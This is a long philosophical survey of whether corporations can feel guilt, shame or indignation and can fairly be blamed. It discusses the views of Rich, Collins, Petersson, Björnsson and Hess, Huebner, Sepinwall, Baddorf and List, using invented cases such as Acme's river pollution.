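Rich (2016), in *The Moral Agency of Corporations and its Implications for Criminal Law Theory*, argues that a company acquires emotions the same way it acquires knowledge. An employee's fear or anger becomes the company's if she acts on it in a part of her job where her acts already count as the company's. A chief executive who angrily berates an employee for missing the company's targets makes the company angry, but one who punches a manager for sleeping with her husband does not. Several people's emotions can also combine. Rich imagines directors who all live in a small town where a scholarship student is murdered. They set up a scholarship because they are sad about the murder, and their sadness becomes part of the company.

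A member's feeling stays private if she never voices it or acts on it. In Rich's example, an employee of an advertising company is privately revolted by the sleazy beer advertisement she is making. If she says so in a meeting and her colleagues decide to run the advertisement anyway, her revulsion forms some part of the company's moral sense. On this view, whether the paralysed firm feels guilty depends on whether its staff have spoken up. If they have raised the injuries in meetings and lost the argument, the firm feels some guilt but fails to act on it, as people often do.

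Rich is more critical of corporate apologies. In his later work, Peter French held that a company's rules can turn an employee's apology into the company's regret even if nobody feels regret, and he compared this to an American president apologising to Hawaiians for past military actions. Rich replies that if people knew the president felt no remorse, even as a member of the nation, they would think the apology was fake.

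Her account makes it rather easy for a company to have an emotion, because one employee can be enough. She compares this to sport, where a player kicks the ball and the team scores the goal. But the rules of football determine whose goal it is, and no comparable rules determine whose sadness it is. We can describe the scholarship completely by saying that the directors were sad and the company acted because of their sadness.

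Stephanie Collins has tried to close this gap, and changed her mind along the way. Her paper *‘The Government Should be Ashamed’* discusses a parent whose child was a patient at Winterbourne View, an English hospital where journalists exposed abuse in 2011. Five years later, the parent said the government should be ashamed of having done nothing. Collins thought such a demand could make sense, because a government can judge that it did wrong, aim to make amends and form intentions to match, even if all its members are indifferent. But she thought it could not have the feeling, which she counted as a shortcoming. On that view, the apologetic firm could have every part of remorse except the feeling.

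Collins (2022) argues in *I, VOLKSWAGEN* that if a company were only a system that produced judgments and intentions, it would be like a complicated robot, and we do not blame robots. She thinks an agent deserves blame only if it has the capacity for moral self-awareness, a felt awareness that it has done wrong. A company has this awareness when a member is aware that "this first-personal agent", meaning the company, did wrong. The member must have the awareness within the remit of her role, because of that role, while performing it, and from the company's point of view. Dan-Cohen's corporation of computers could not have this awareness because it has no members who can feel.

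The last condition excludes a lot. In a later paper, *Group Blameworthiness and Group Rights*, Collins gives the example of a university that drops in the international rankings. A lecturer who privately cares nothing for rankings may still feel humiliated at work, because the university's culture expects its staff to care about them. The feeling occurs in her, but the concern behind it comes from the university, so Collins attributes the whole emotion to the university. Hunger cannot be attributed to a group in this way, even among hunger strikers, because it is a mere feeling, with no judgment that the group could have supplied.

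Collins expects critics to say that the company's guilt is then just an employee's guilt. She answers that a cake depends on its ingredients without being identical to any of them. The company's guilt likewise needs someone's feeling, but it also needs a role and a point of view that exist only because the company does. This is a good reply, but it leaves open whether the company feels anything. When the lecturer is humiliated, one subject feels bad, for a reason that comes from the university. Collins points out that the lecturer is a material part of the university. A person's headache also occurs in a part of her, but she suffers it, and it is hard to see in what sense a university suffers when one of its lecturers does.

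The staff of the paralysed firm think it did wrong, but as far as anyone can tell from its conduct, the firm's position is that it has nothing to put right. On Collins's account, their guilt is therefore not guilt from the firm's point of view, unless the firm's informal culture, which she counts as part of that point of view, has come to include the judgment that the firm did wrong.

The apologetic firm may do better. If its board voted on the conditions one by one, the firm's own position is that it is to blame. A press officer who privately disagrees could adopt that position while she drafts the apology, and feel guilty as the firm. This is possible if people can feel guilty without thinking themselves at fault, as Darin Strauss did after the road accident. Collins may therefore be able to handle Shoemaker's pure cases, in which no member agrees with the company's verdict. Even if nobody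 at the firm feels anything, the firm is still open to blame, because Collins requires only the capacity for guilt. The drawback is that one press officer's brief guilt could count as the guilt of a company with thousands of employees.

### Guilt from the group's perspective

Petersson agrees with Tollefsen that only individuals feel guilt, but he thinks a feeling can be collective in a further sense. Jaspers could have felt guilty about what the Germans had done, in the way one is embarrassed by a relative. Petersson thinks he may instead have felt guilty from the perspective of the German people, with whom he identified. He compares this to memory. A man who remembers falling off a wall as a child may picture only the wall and the ground, but the accuracy of his memory depends on what happened then, not now. The past is the standpoint of the memory without being part of the picture, and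 Petersson thinks "we" can be the standpoint of an emotion in the same way.

Blomberg and Petersson (2024), in *Collective Blameworthiness and the Group's Perspective*, illustrate the difference this makes with an example. Agnetha, Björn and Benny are close friends in a research team, and all three come to see their colleague Frida as odd. Björn and Benny make fun of her, and she becomes severely depressed. Agnetha has always treated her with respect. If Agnetha asks what she should have done, given how the others behaved, she may find no fault with herself. If she asks what the three of them should have done, she will feel that they wronged Frida, and she will have a reason to apologise for the group and to press Björn and Benny to apologise too.

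This is also Blomberg and Petersson's answer to the worry that blaming a group punishes its innocent members. Agnetha can feel guilty from one perspective and innocent from the other, and she did share the attitude behind the teasing. The answer is less convincing for their other example, Patrick, a football fan who tries to stop his fellow supporters wrecking a train carriage and even takes hold of one of them. They think guilt may be fitting for him too, as long as he still identifies with the group. It is hard to see why he should feel worse than a passenger who did nothing, just because he supports the same club.

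The account is meant for groups without a formal structure. It applies only to people who could identify with the group when it did wrong, which is easier if they share a space and can talk freely. Three friends in a laboratory meet this condition, but a night cleaner at one of a company's overseas plants may not.

Petersson does not think the apologetic firm shows guilt. Someone who breaks a friend's vase by pure accident may apologise and pay for it, and the law often makes companies compensate customers whether or not they were at fault. Some firms even calculate the cost of apologies and lawsuits before they make the harmful decision. He has also noticed that company representatives who want to express concern for victims usually speak for themselves and their colleagues, not for the impersonal company. In the paralysed firm, the staff's guilt could be just what Petersson thinks blame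 should produce. But such guilt is supposed to make people urge one another to put things right. If the staff have urged one another to act and nothing has changed, something in the way the firm is run must have stopped them from succeeding.

### What it takes for an emotion to be the company's own

The paralysed firm is therefore the harder case for people who reject P2. Its staff feel as much guilt as anyone could ask for, yet the man who cannot climb his stairs still has good reason to be angry with the firm. He needs their guilt to affect the firm's decisions, for example through a rule that the board must answer any employee who reports an injury. Members' guilt is not enough, as P2 claims, but the argument so far supports only a moderate version of P2, on which an emotion is the company's own if members have it in their roles and it can shape what the company does. Rich describes companies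 that sometimes meet this condition, and Collins comes close.

A stricter version of P2 requires the company itself to feel the emotion, and none of these accounts shows that it does. Whether the argument needs the strict version depends on why emotions matter. The moderate version is enough for the perception claim, since members can do the noticing. The strict version is more plausible if blame is meant to hurt, because then it matters who gets hurt. Petersson accepts that blaming a company, if it works, merely makes its members feel guilty. Functionalists such as Björnsson and Hess would start from the apologetic firm and ask whether a company's own procedures could serve the same function as guilt without anyone in it feeling guilty.

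## Functional equivalents of guilt and indignation

The apologetic firm publishes an apology and pays the people with damaged lungs, although nobody who works there feels guilty. According to Björnsson and Hess, such a firm may have all the features of guilt that moral agency requires. If they are right, P3 is false on its functional reading, because a company could be in a state that functions as guilt does even when none of its members is in such a state. They argue for this by asking what guilt does, which of its functions a moral agent needs, and whether a company's procedures could perform them.

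### Beliefs and desires first

A functionalist account of a mental state identifies the state by its causes and effects, regardless of what the state is made of. For example, a functionalist might say that the belief that it is raining is whatever state is usually caused by rain and leads a person who wants to stay dry to pick up an umbrella.

Björnsson and Hess begin with a company's commitments, which they call "rationally equivalent" to beliefs, desires and intentions because they play the role that those states play in rational agency. Their example is Acme, a fictional chemical firm whose position is that new products are a good way to increase profit. When its directors consider making steel additives, they reason from that position and from Acme's goals. Their decision then guides what the staff do, and Acme revises the plan if the facts change. Björnsson and Hess think such commitments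 are literally beliefs and desires on several standard theories, but their argument does not depend on this.

Björnsson and Hess reject the objection that Acme is only a puppet of its staff because it does nothing unless they act. Human decisions likewise depend on events in the brain that nobody chooses, they argue, but a person is not a puppet of those events as long as her own commitments largely shape how they influence her. Acme's commitments similarly shape what its employees do at work. The parallel is imperfect because employees, unlike brain cells, have careers to advance. Björnsson and Hess accept that an employee may abuse the system, or that a misunderstanding may become policy. But people's beliefs are still their own when they acquire them through wishful thinking, and in the same way a badly formed commitment is Acme's if it guides what Acme does.

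### What guilt contributes

Björnsson and Hess do not try to define guilt. They list the features that people closely associate with it, and then look for any that full moral agency might require and that companies could not have. If there are none, the fact that companies lack the human emotion is no objection to their being moral agents. In their list, a guilty agent:

- believes that it is to blame for something bad, which came about through its ill will or lack of proper regard;
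- keeps its attention on its own blame;
- feels sadness and regret, perhaps mixed with anger at itself, and is ready to be submissive;
- holds itself responsible, by expressing these feelings, accepting treatment that would otherwise be disrespectful, and bearing the costs of compensation or penance;
- is disposed to change its ways so as to respect the values it ignored, and to show that it is willing to;
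- takes its response to be appropriate, and responds at least partly non-strategically, because it did wrong and not because responding will pay.

Their list for indignation mirrors the one for guilt. An indignant agent believes that somebody else is to blame, attends to that, and is angry enough to blame the offender openly. Its anger softens if the offender shows guilt and hardens otherwise.

Any company that can act freely can do much of what is on the list for guilt, such as paying victims, apologizing and making sacrifices. Björnsson and Hess think the serious doubts concern two less visible roles, taken from Paul Russell, that correspond to the motivation and perception claims. In its motivational role, guilt moves an agent to put things right for reasons other than fear or reputation. In their epistemic role, moral emotions keep the morally important features of a situation in view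 when other concerns compete. Björnsson and Hess have to show that a company can fill both roles by other means.

### Acme and the river

Acme is making a large profit from its steel additives when a competitor, B-Corp, publishes a detailed accusation that Acme's new production line has polluted the river beside its plant. After a public outcry, Acme quickly investigates and finds that the line uses the polluting chemicals, lacks safety measures that would have prevented a leak, and has been using more solvent than it should. The table compares what Acme does next with the features of guilt.

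| Feature of guilt | What Acme does |
|---|---|
| Belief that it is to blame | The board votes unanimously that Acme is responsible for the pollution |
| Attention to its own blame | Acme hires a consultant to find out what went wrong inside the company |
| Regret, self-directed anger, submissiveness | It officially reprimands the managers who designed and ran the line, and becomes almost obsequious on other environmental issues |
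| Readiness to bear costs | It gives money to causes connected with the river and begins an expensive assessment, as a first step towards cleaning up |
| Disposition to change | The consultant addresses the causes, and staff grow more careful until care becomes the norm |
| Non-strategic response | Acme acts on its position that compensating and apologising is what one does when one is responsible for harm |

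Björnsson and Hess stress that no employee has to believe that Acme did anything wrong. Some may think the accusation is a mistake, or that the harm was too slight to matter, and still carry out the new policies, just as they would have made steel additives without believing the additives would sell. No one has to plan all of the reform, either. After the outcry, employees may become more patient with greener alternatives without thinking about it, and the change lasts if their colleagues tolerate or reward it.

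The first and third rows of the table need qualification. Guilt concerns a failure of regard, so to have the first feature, Acme must hold that it was careless. A board can accept responsibility for pollution without holding this, much as an insurer accepts responsibility for a dented car. The reprimands suggest that Acme does hold it, and Björnsson and Hess describe the company as trying to correct its own lack of concern. In the third row, the reprimand stands in for anger, but nothing at Acme corresponds to sadness. Björnsson and Hess reply, in the most disputed step of their argument, that moral agency does not require the purely felt part of guilt.

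The consultants then finish a thorough investigation and conclude that the pollution came from B-Corp's own plant nearby, and that B-Corp probably accused Acme to escape the blame. Acme now takes the position that B-Corp is at fault (the belief). It withdraws its apologies, drops its submissive manner and publishes the findings (open blame). Its departments propose increasingly severe retaliation as B-Corp keeps denying responsibility, much as indignation tends to harden when the offender shows no guilt. Acme's guilt was based on a mistake, but people, at least, can feel real guilt over something they wrongly believe they did.

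The paralysed firm's staff feel terrible, but the firm itself does not hold that it is to blame, takes on no burdens and changes nothing, so it lacks nearly everything on the list. On Björnsson and Hess's account, it has less of what matters than a company whose staff are indifferent but whose procedures work.

Someone might object that people who blame Acme are really blaming its chief executive or board, since they are satisfied only when those at the top take notice. Björnsson and Hess reply that an individual's response also satisfies us only when our complaint reaches the parts of her mind that evaluate and decide, yet we blame her and not those parts. They add that the directors may also be to blame, just as two people who act together can both be to blame.

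### Running the argument in reverse

Björnsson and Hess argue that if functionalist arguments show that companies have equivalents of beliefs and desires, then similar arguments show that they can have equivalents of guilt and indignation. They do not try to prove that companies have beliefs and desires. Votes, policies and assigned tasks make it Acme's position that steel additives are profitable, and the same mechanisms make it Acme's position that it polluted a river. Anyone who accepts the first but rejects the second needs to explain the difference.

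A reader who is sure that a chemical company cannot be in any state like guilt may conclude that the functionalist argument proves too much, and that companies do not have beliefs either. Björnsson and Hess acknowledge this possibility, and Velasquez, who thinks companies have intentions only in an "as-if" sense, would presumably welcome that conclusion. But such a reader also has to treat the varnish firm's conclusion that it is to blame as mere shorthand, even though two of its three directors reject it.

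Anyone who accepts both corporate agency and P3 has to find something that guilt needs and belief does not. The obvious candidate is feeling. Shoemaker looks to the exchange between blamer and blamed, and holds that companies can act in blameworthy ways but lack the capacities for receiving angry blame. A less obvious candidate is the ability to want something besides profit for its own sake. A company could have perfectly good beliefs and desires yet want only profit for its own sake, and would then apologise only when doing so was profitable. The conditional therefore holds only for companies that can have aims besides profit, as Björnsson and Hess assume Acme does.

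Their claim also depends on facts about real companies. Acme is invented, so its story shows only that such a firm is possible. For evidence that Acme's mechanisms exist, Björnsson and Hess refer to the business ethicist Kenneth Goodpaster's studies of how firms build a conscience into their routines. According to P3, no corporation is ever in such a state, so one well-documented firm would refute it.

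### Whether a company notices enough

McKenna highly doubts that actual companies respond to a wide enough range of reasons to count as morally responsible. For example, a company may notice that polluting a river will lead to lawsuits but miss that a widow can no longer bear to visit the riverbank where she scattered her husband's ashes.

Björnsson and Hess reply that a company can draw on human understanding and still make its own decisions. Acme already employs people to spot profitable openings. It can also hire or promote people with a good practical understanding of guilt and responsibility, and take what they notice into account when making decisions. It can use promotions, penalties and policies to keep everyone else attentive to these matters, as it already does with production.

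This shows that a company has access to any reason its members can see, but an employee's insight may never affect a decision. Subordinates can keep news of the widow from a board, just as they can keep a cleaner plan from an environmentally minded one. The number of moral reasons a company responds to depends on its reporting lines, so McKenna could be right about many companies and wrong about others.

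Björnsson and Hess accept that companies vary in this way. They add that a company with poor moral capacities can often improve them by creating a post or changing a procedure, and is better placed to do so than a person whose moral emotions are stunted. They apply the same method to caring about others, which Tollefsen worried companies could not do. On their account, a company cares in the sense that matters if it can recognise morally important features of a situation, respond to them non-strategically, and re-examine its priorities when it finds that it has responded badly.

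### Whether corporate contrition is always strategic

A company might do everything in the table purely to protect its sales. Acme is an awkward example for Björnsson and Hess because it investigates only after a public outcry and makes what they call "highly publicized" donations. Its indignation is also weak evidence of a moral motive, since a company that cared only about its image would be just as quick to announce that a rival was the real polluter.

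The philosopher Bill Wringe has suggested that a group is insincere only if its actions fail to match its words. Björnsson and Hess think this does not address the main worry, because a company can do what it says and still act for the wrong reasons. They distinguish Acme's reasons for adopting a commitment from its reasons for acting on it now. Acme may have adopted a policy of taking responsibility partly for the sake of its image. But once it has the policy, a finding that Acme is responsible triggers compensation directly, without anyone calculating whether this will benefit the company. Similarly, human guilt may have evolved because it helped our ancestors get on with their neighbours, but nobody concludes from this that people who feel guilty are only being tactical.

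This is a good reply as far as it goes, and it distinguishes two kinds of apology that look alike from outside. The firm's apology was non-strategic, in the sense that Björnsson and Hess require, if its board concluded that the firm was to blame and the firm then followed its rule for such cases, but not if its lawyers had worked out that an apology was cheaper than a trial.

The comparison with evolution is weaker over time, however, because a board can repeal a compensation policy at its next meeting, whereas a person cannot choose to lose her capacity for guilt when it becomes a burden. A company's reasons for keeping its policy therefore matter as well as its reasons for following it in a particular case. If the company keeps the policy only while it is profitable, the policy is still indirectly strategic.

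Outsiders can sometimes find evidence of whether a company has a functional equivalent of guilt. One useful sign is what it does when nobody is watching, for example when it discovers a leak that no one else knows about. Mitsubishi's apology to James Murphy, a former prisoner of war, is a mixed case. LeBar reports that the company insisted on apologising in private, with the press waiting elsewhere, which would be an odd choice if it mainly wanted publicity. But Mitsubishi would apologise only if it was sure in advance that Murphy would accept.

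We should not ask for purer motives from companies than from people. *Corporate Moral Credit* argues that a company can deserve credit for doing the right thing even if it also cares about profit and competitive advantage. *Corporate Sincerity* proposes that a company is sincere if the values its statement or act is meant to express are actually guiding it. An apology made partly to protect the share price can pass this test, as long as the company would have made a similar one out of concern for the victims alone.

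Björnsson and Hess ask whether legal frameworks should leave companies more room for priorities other than shareholder profit, and mention benefit corporations, a legal form that does so. They do not claim that the law makes non-strategic behaviour easy for companies. They also think public anger can be worthwhile even when a company has no equivalent of guilt, because the pressure may lead it to set up the procedures it lacks.

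### Fear on a ship and in an election campaign

Björnsson and Hess claim only that companies can have a substitute for guilt that is good enough for moral agency. In *Genuinely collective emotions*, Bryce Huebner goes further, claiming that some groups can have real emotions. His example is fear, which is simpler than guilt because it requires no idea of wrongdoing.

Suppose a raccoon leaps out of a dustbin and growls at you as you walk home. Part of your brain registers danger before you have worked out what the animal is. Your attention narrows to it, your heart speeds up, your muscles tense, and you start looking for a way out. Huebner thinks fear consists in processes like these working together as a single state that represents something as dangerous and redirects what you do. None of the separate processes is afraid, so he sees no reason in principle why people could not carry them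 out for a group.

Huebner first tries this on the crew of the USS Palau, a navy ship, which the anthropologist Edwin Hutchins had studied. As the ship returned to port, it lost steam pressure and could no longer slow down by reversing its propellers. The engineer shut the throttles and warned the bridge. An officer had the rudders centred, which Huebner compares to tensing one's muscles, and the captain ordered a crew to stand ready with the anchor. Some of the navigators' instruments had stopped working, so they turned to a chart and found new ways to work out the ship's position. The crew thus detected a danger, shifted its attention and prepared to respond.

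Huebner then withdraws the example. Marcus Hedahl persuaded him that naval crews train to face danger without fear, and the captain had sounded almost bored. Huebner concludes that the ship detected danger but was not afraid, because it lacked agitation.

Huebner's replacement example is John McCain and Sarah Palin's campaign in the last days of the 2008 US presidential election. He says the pollsters stopped attending to what was going well, the strategists thought only about threats, and each new move was little more than a reaction to Barack Obama's campaign. Some staff were still hopeful and others were angry or sad, so he doubts that adding up their feelings would explain how the campaign behaved. He admits that nobody has done the fieldwork needed to confirm this, and his argument also assumes that groups can represent the world. His description does not rule out the simpler explanation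 that a few frightened strategists could have made the whole campaign act frightened.

Huebner's reason for withdrawing the naval example creates a difficulty for Björnsson and Hess. They argue that Acme's guilt could be non-strategic because explicit policies, assigned tasks and training make the right response automatic. The same things made the crew of the Palau calm. A company with a well-drilled procedure for accepting blame might process its wrongs as smoothly as the crew handled the ship's loss of steam, and by Huebner's standard it would have detected a wrong without feeling guilty about it. Björnsson and Hess can reply that their argument never required a real emotion. But guilt serves partly to interrupt an agent, and an agent most needs interrupting when it has done a kind of wrong for which it has no procedure. Acme's guilt is most like an emotion where its reforms conflict with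 established habits and disrupt the company.

Both arguments assume that emotions need not depend on a brain like ours, and Huebner also defends this assumption. Some scientists and philosophers classify emotions by the brain structures that humans share with other mammals, and a company has none of these. Huebner thinks emotions are like vodka, which can be made from anything containing sugars that yeast can ferment, and not like bourbon, which must be made from at least 51 per cent corn. If emotions required particular brain structures, an intelligent alien with a different evolutionary history could never be afraid, whatever it did. Huebner thinks it is too easy to settle the matter by definition in this way.

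### A corporate equivalent of shame

Björnsson and Hess mention shame only in passing. The application of their method to shame and the list of features below are this reference's own.

*Shame and Moral Responsibility of Organised Collectives* (2018) adds an audience to the usual contrast between guilt about a deed and shame about oneself. Shame, as the paper defines it, arises when other people know of the wrong or might find out, whereas guilt does not depend on anyone else knowing. The paper concludes that what organisations have in place of self-blame is closer to shame than to guilt. To see whether it is right, we can describe shame by its role. An ashamed agent:

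- believes that a wrong shows something bad about the kind of agent it is;
- attends to how it looks to people who know, or might find out;
- wants to hide;
- is disposed to become a different kind of agent;
- responds at least partly non-strategically, because it minds the failing, or the low opinion of others, for its own sake.

The varnish firm could have most of these features. Suppose an inquiry reports that the firm normally skimped on tests, and the board accepts the finding. The firm then believes something bad about itself, not just about one product. Its press office follows what customers and reporters are saying. It hides by settling claims on confidential terms and selling the varnish under a new name. It could also replace the people who set the testing budget and rewrite the rules they worked under. Companies have more means than any person of monitoring and managing how they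 look, which supports the 2018 paper's conclusion.

Moral agency does not need all of this, and hiding usually interferes with it. But it may need the ability to judge patterns in one's own conduct as well as single acts. This ability is especially useful for companies, whose wrongs often come from standing rules. A firm that made amends for one bad batch without changing its testing budget would do the same thing again. Acme's guilt already involves some of this ability, since Acme tries to correct its lack of concern as well as its leaking production line.

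The non-strategic feature is harder for a company to have with shame than with guilt. A firm can follow a rule of compensating victims regardless of who is watching. But shame involves caring what others think, and others' good opinion is worth money to a company. When a firm's reputation falls, it has a commercial reason to respond just as shame would make it respond, so it is very difficult to tell whether it cares about the disgrace or only about the lost sales.

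Legal writers have long hoped that companies care about disgrace. Fisse, in *The Use of Publicity as a Criminal Sanction Against Business Corporations*, discusses formally publicising a company's offences to lower its prestige rather than to cost it money. The US Sentencing Commission included a publicity sanction in its first guidelines for punishing organisations in 1992, but according to Thomas and Diamantis (2024), courts have imposed it barely a handful of times since. Regulators elsewhere have named offenders more often, and van Erp, in *Shaming and Compliance*, finds the effects difficult to predict and control. None of this shows that companies care about their standing apart from its financial value.

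Members' shame is a separate matter. *Shame in Response to Institutional Failure* (2026) examines why it may be fitting for members of an institution to feel ashamed of wrongs they played no part in, using the Dutch child benefit scandal as its main case. Like the staff of the paralysed firm, these members could be deeply ashamed while the institution went on as before.

Collins suggests that telling an organisation itself that it ought to be ashamed could mean demanding that it attend to what it has done. It could also mean demanding that, in future, the organisation regularly check whether it has acted shamefully and put itself in situations where its shameful acts will come to light. The varnish firm could meet this last demand by letting outside inspectors test its products and publish the results. If it invited them before any scandal, and kept them on after it had lost customers because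 of their findings, it would be hard to explain its behaviour by its concern for sales.

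## Whether guilt has to be felt

Björnsson and Hess regard Acme's response to the pollution as a good enough equivalent of guilt, but someone who used to fish in the river might disagree. As far as anyone can tell, there is nothing it is like to be Acme, so it made amends without feeling bad. Philosophers use "phenomenal consciousness", or "felt experience", for what it is like to be in a state. The most direct defence of P3 is that guilt requires felt experience.

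### Sepinwall's argument against blaming companies

Amy Sepinwall, who teaches at the Wharton School of the University of Pennsylvania, developed this defence in a chapter of the 2016 book *The Moral Responsibility of Firms*. Her argument runs:

1. It makes sense to blame only a being that can feel guilt.
2. Guilt requires affect, which is the capacity to have feelings.
3. Companies have no affect.

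Therefore it makes no sense to blame a company.

Sepinwall's conclusion is about whether a company is fit to be blamed, so she can grant that it is a moral agent. Most people assume that any moral agent who does wrong is open to blame, and she thinks this assumption has stalled the debate about corporate responsibility. In *The Unemotional Corporation*, a short INSEAD Knowledge essay for a general audience, she makes the stronger claim that one needs emotion even to know right from wrong, because one has to imagine being on the receiving end of an act and draw on memories of something similar. This is a version of the perception claim, and a company can partly meet its requirement through its members.

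Few people dispute the third premise, although Rich does. The argument depends mostly on the first. Sepinwall defends it by describing the sensations blame causes, such as a sinking feeling in the stomach and an "internal cringe", and she suggests that inflicting them may be a large part of what blaming is about. She asked in an interview with Wharton Magazine what sense there is in blaming an entity that cannot feel them.

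But Sepinwall describes causing guilt as only part of the purpose of blame, and her first premise requires more than that. People also blame to side with a victim, or to make clear that they won't tolerate something. If blame has several purposes and a company can't serve one of them, blaming a company might still make sense, even if it is less satisfying than blaming a person. People blame the dead too, who feel nothing. Sepinwall could reply that a dead general was once able to feel guilty and a company never was, but this makes the sensations of guilt seem less important, since nobody who blames the general expects him to feel them.

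Sepinwall does not want companies to escape punishment. In Corporate Crime Reporter's interview *Amy Sepinwall on Blame Emotion and the Corporation*, she points out that we may not punish a human adult to deter others unless that person is guilty. A company is not a moral person and has no such protection, so the state would only have to show that punishing it is likely to deter. Companies are therefore easier to punish in one respect if they are not blameworthy. She doubts that criminal law is the right way to punish them if its purpose is to direct a community's outrage at an offender and make the offender feel guilty. She would also limit corporate spending on elections, because she thinks that people need empathy to form a view of how a society should be run.

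Sepinwall would blame the company's members, especially its executives, whether or not they were personally at fault. The state could punish them indirectly by damaging the company, which is their project, for example by barring it from public contracts. Baddorf (2016), in *Phenomenal consciousness, collective mentality, and collective moral responsibility*, describes a case that is awkward for this proposal, though he uses it to make a different point. In 1979 an Air New Zealand flight from Auckland crashed into Mount Erebus, killing everyone on board. Somebody had changed the route in the autopilot and nobody had told the pilot. Airlines usually passed on such changes by word of mouth, and investigators concluded that neither the staff on duty nor the people who had designed the system could be held responsible. On Sepinwall's view, the victims' relatives should direct their anger at the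 airline's executives. The executives could feel guilty, but that is a poor reason for being angry at them if they did nothing wrong.

### Three reasons why the feeling might matter

Björnsson and Hess consider three reasons for thinking that felt experience matters more to guilt than to belief. One is that guilt is a feeling, whereas nobody supposes that believing that steel prices are rising has to feel like anything. They do not contest this, because they are looking only for the parts of guilt that a moral agent needs. *Corporate Moral Credit* similarly argues that what matters about goodwill is how it guides an agent, not whether the agent has affect. Sepinwall's second premise may therefore be true without doing much to support her conclusion. If a company's equivalent of guilt is enough for blame, her first premise is false, and if it isn't, she needs to explain what is missing.

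The feeling might also be what produces guilt's effects, as when the engineer at the varnish firm remembers the test she faked and the discomfort crowds out the thought that nobody will ever find out. Björnsson and Hess think that policies and assigned tasks can have the same effects in a company, and they make a similar point about consciousness in general. On some theories, its main function is to bring together information from many sources and make it available wherever an agent makes decisions, and companies do this with reports, meetings and circulars. Once a company can do everything that the feeling does, Björnsson and Hess see no further role for the feeling, and they challenge sceptics to name one.

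The reply refutes the claim that only a feeling could do what guilt does, but it leaves open how well companies do it. A firm can take the lung injuries off its agenda as easily as it can repeal a compensation policy, whereas the engineer's discomfort comes back whether or not she wants it to.

Finally, people who are indignant seem to want the wrongdoer to be pained. An apology, a cheque and a new policy may not satisfy them if they suspect that the wrongdoer doesn't mind. This is close to Sepinwall's own reason. Björnsson and Hess reply that a full moral agent need not be able to feel pain, since an agent that notices its wrongs and corrects them for the right reasons is already an adequate target of indignation. They also propose a substitute for pain. They suggest that pain suits indignation because it disrupts the wrongdoer and because the wrongdoer would rather avoid it. A company that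 has the equivalent of guilt sets out to change its values, but its existing plans and habits rest partly on the old ones. The two conflict, and the company has a reason to want the conflict to end.

At the varnish firm, this might mean that the board orders six months of testing for every product while the sales staff still earn bonuses for launching quickly. Launches are delayed, departments quarrel, and two managers who built their careers on fast launches resign. The firm is worse off by its own standards because it accepted that it had done wrong. A fine would not achieve this, since a firm can pay one without accepting that it did wrong.

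It is less clear whether disruption satisfies indignation as well as pain does. A firm that moves to new accounting software may suffer just as much turmoil, so disruption would have to satisfy indignation mainly because of its connection with the wrong. The amount of disruption also depends on how hard the firm finds it to change. A firm with flexible procedures might reform in two weeks with hardly any conflict, and it would be strange to call it less guilty than a firm that struggled. People differ in this way too, but we usually want a wrongdoer to mind what she did, rather than to find it difficult to become better.

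Kendy Hess later defended the wider view on her own in "Does the Machine Need a Ghost?" (2018), which argues that companies can be moral agents by Kant's standards without felt experience. She takes three increasingly demanding accounts of what Kant requires and argues that companies can meet all of them. The first asks an agent to act on principles that everyone could adopt and to treat people as ends in themselves. The second asks it to give itself those principles, and the third asks it to act out of respect for the moral law. Kant described respect as a feeling, though one that reason produces, so Hess has to treat it as a way of being guided by the law, much as she and Björnsson treat guilt. Sepinwall could accept this whole argument, because it concerns moral agency and not blame.

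### Baddorf's case for a mind that feels

Baddorf's argument depends on Shoemaker's distinction between kinds of responsibility. An agent is answerable if others can fairly ask why it acted as it did and be disappointed by a poor answer. It is accountable if the people it has slighted can fairly blame it in anger. Baddorf accepts that companies can be answerable and that they can have characters that deserve admiration or disdain. He denies that they can be accountable, because accountability requires a mind, a mind requires the capacity for felt experience, and companies lack that capacity.

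The claim about minds comes from the philosophers Uriah Kriegel and Terence Horgan. On their view, felt states are mental in their own right, and unfelt states such as stored memories count as mental only through their connections with felt ones. Baddorf pictures a mind as a core of experience with an outer layer attached. A written sentence is about something but belongs to no mind, because it has no core to attach to. He thinks the same is true of a company's plans.

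One might object that a company does have a core, which is the experiences of its members. Philosophers who think that minds can extend beyond the body cite Otto, a forgetful man who writes everything he needs to know in a notebook and consults it as other people consult their memories. If the notebook can be part of Otto's mind, perhaps a firm's files can be part of a mind too. Baddorf replies that the notebook would be part of Otto's mind without creating a second mind made of Otto and his notebook. Similarly, a firm's files might extend the minds of the staff who use them without giving the firm a mind of its own.

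Baddorf offers two reasons for thinking that accountability needs a mind. The simpler one comes from Shoemaker. When you are angry at someone for insulting you, you want more than an apology and better conduct in future. You also want her to appreciate what the insult was like for you, and she can do that only by feeling something of it herself. A company cannot feel anything, so it can never appreciate the insult in this way.

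Baddorf's other reason is more technical. If a company's beliefs and plans don't get their content from felt experience, they must get it some other way. Baddorf thinks the best account is that a company believes something when an ideal observer would find it useful to interpret the company as believing it. But nobody becomes accountable merely because it is useful to treat her as accountable. Functionalists will not be much troubled by this, since they think the company's beliefs consist in how it operates and need no observer. The argument is persuasive mainly to people who already think all meaning derives from experience.

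Baddorf also replies directly to Björnsson and Hess with the example of a gym teacher who shames pupils for playing badly, so that embarrassment will make them concentrate, apologise to their teammates and improve. The embarrassment does the jobs that Björnsson and Hess assign to guilt, though none of the pupils has done anything wrong. Baddorf concludes that doing these jobs is enough only for answerability. But the example leaves out part of Björnsson and Hess's account. Their guilty agent also believes that it is to blame because it showed ill will or too little regard for others, and a pupil who drops a catch need not believe this. This objection does not affect Baddorf's claim that anger is a demand to be understood from the inside. If he is right about that, the varnish firm's turmoil is not a substitute for pain, because the firm would not learn from it what it is like to be unable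 to climb one's own stairs.

### Whether a company might feel after all

Sepinwall and Baddorf both assume that companies feel nothing. Baddorf says he knows of nobody who clearly claims otherwise, and adds that if companies did have feelings, we would have to worry about hurting them. Christian List examines the assumption more closely in *What is it like to be a group agent?* (2015), which separates awareness from experience. An agent is aware of something if it has the information and can use it. Organisations are plainly conscious of things in this sense, as when the FBI is aware of a suspect. List's university can also be said to sleep when its offices close for the holidays and its email systems send automatic replies, and to wake early if a scandal breaks.

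Experience is harder to establish, because we would need a principle that connects how a system functions with whether it feels. List considers several. If every agent has experiences, then companies do, but so might thermostats. If only living brains have them, then companies do not, but neither would an intelligent alien with a different biology. Global workspace theory ties consciousness to a central exchange that gathers information from specialised parts of a system and sends it back out to them. A company whose head office does this well could qualify, but List suspects that the theory explains only awareness, not experience.

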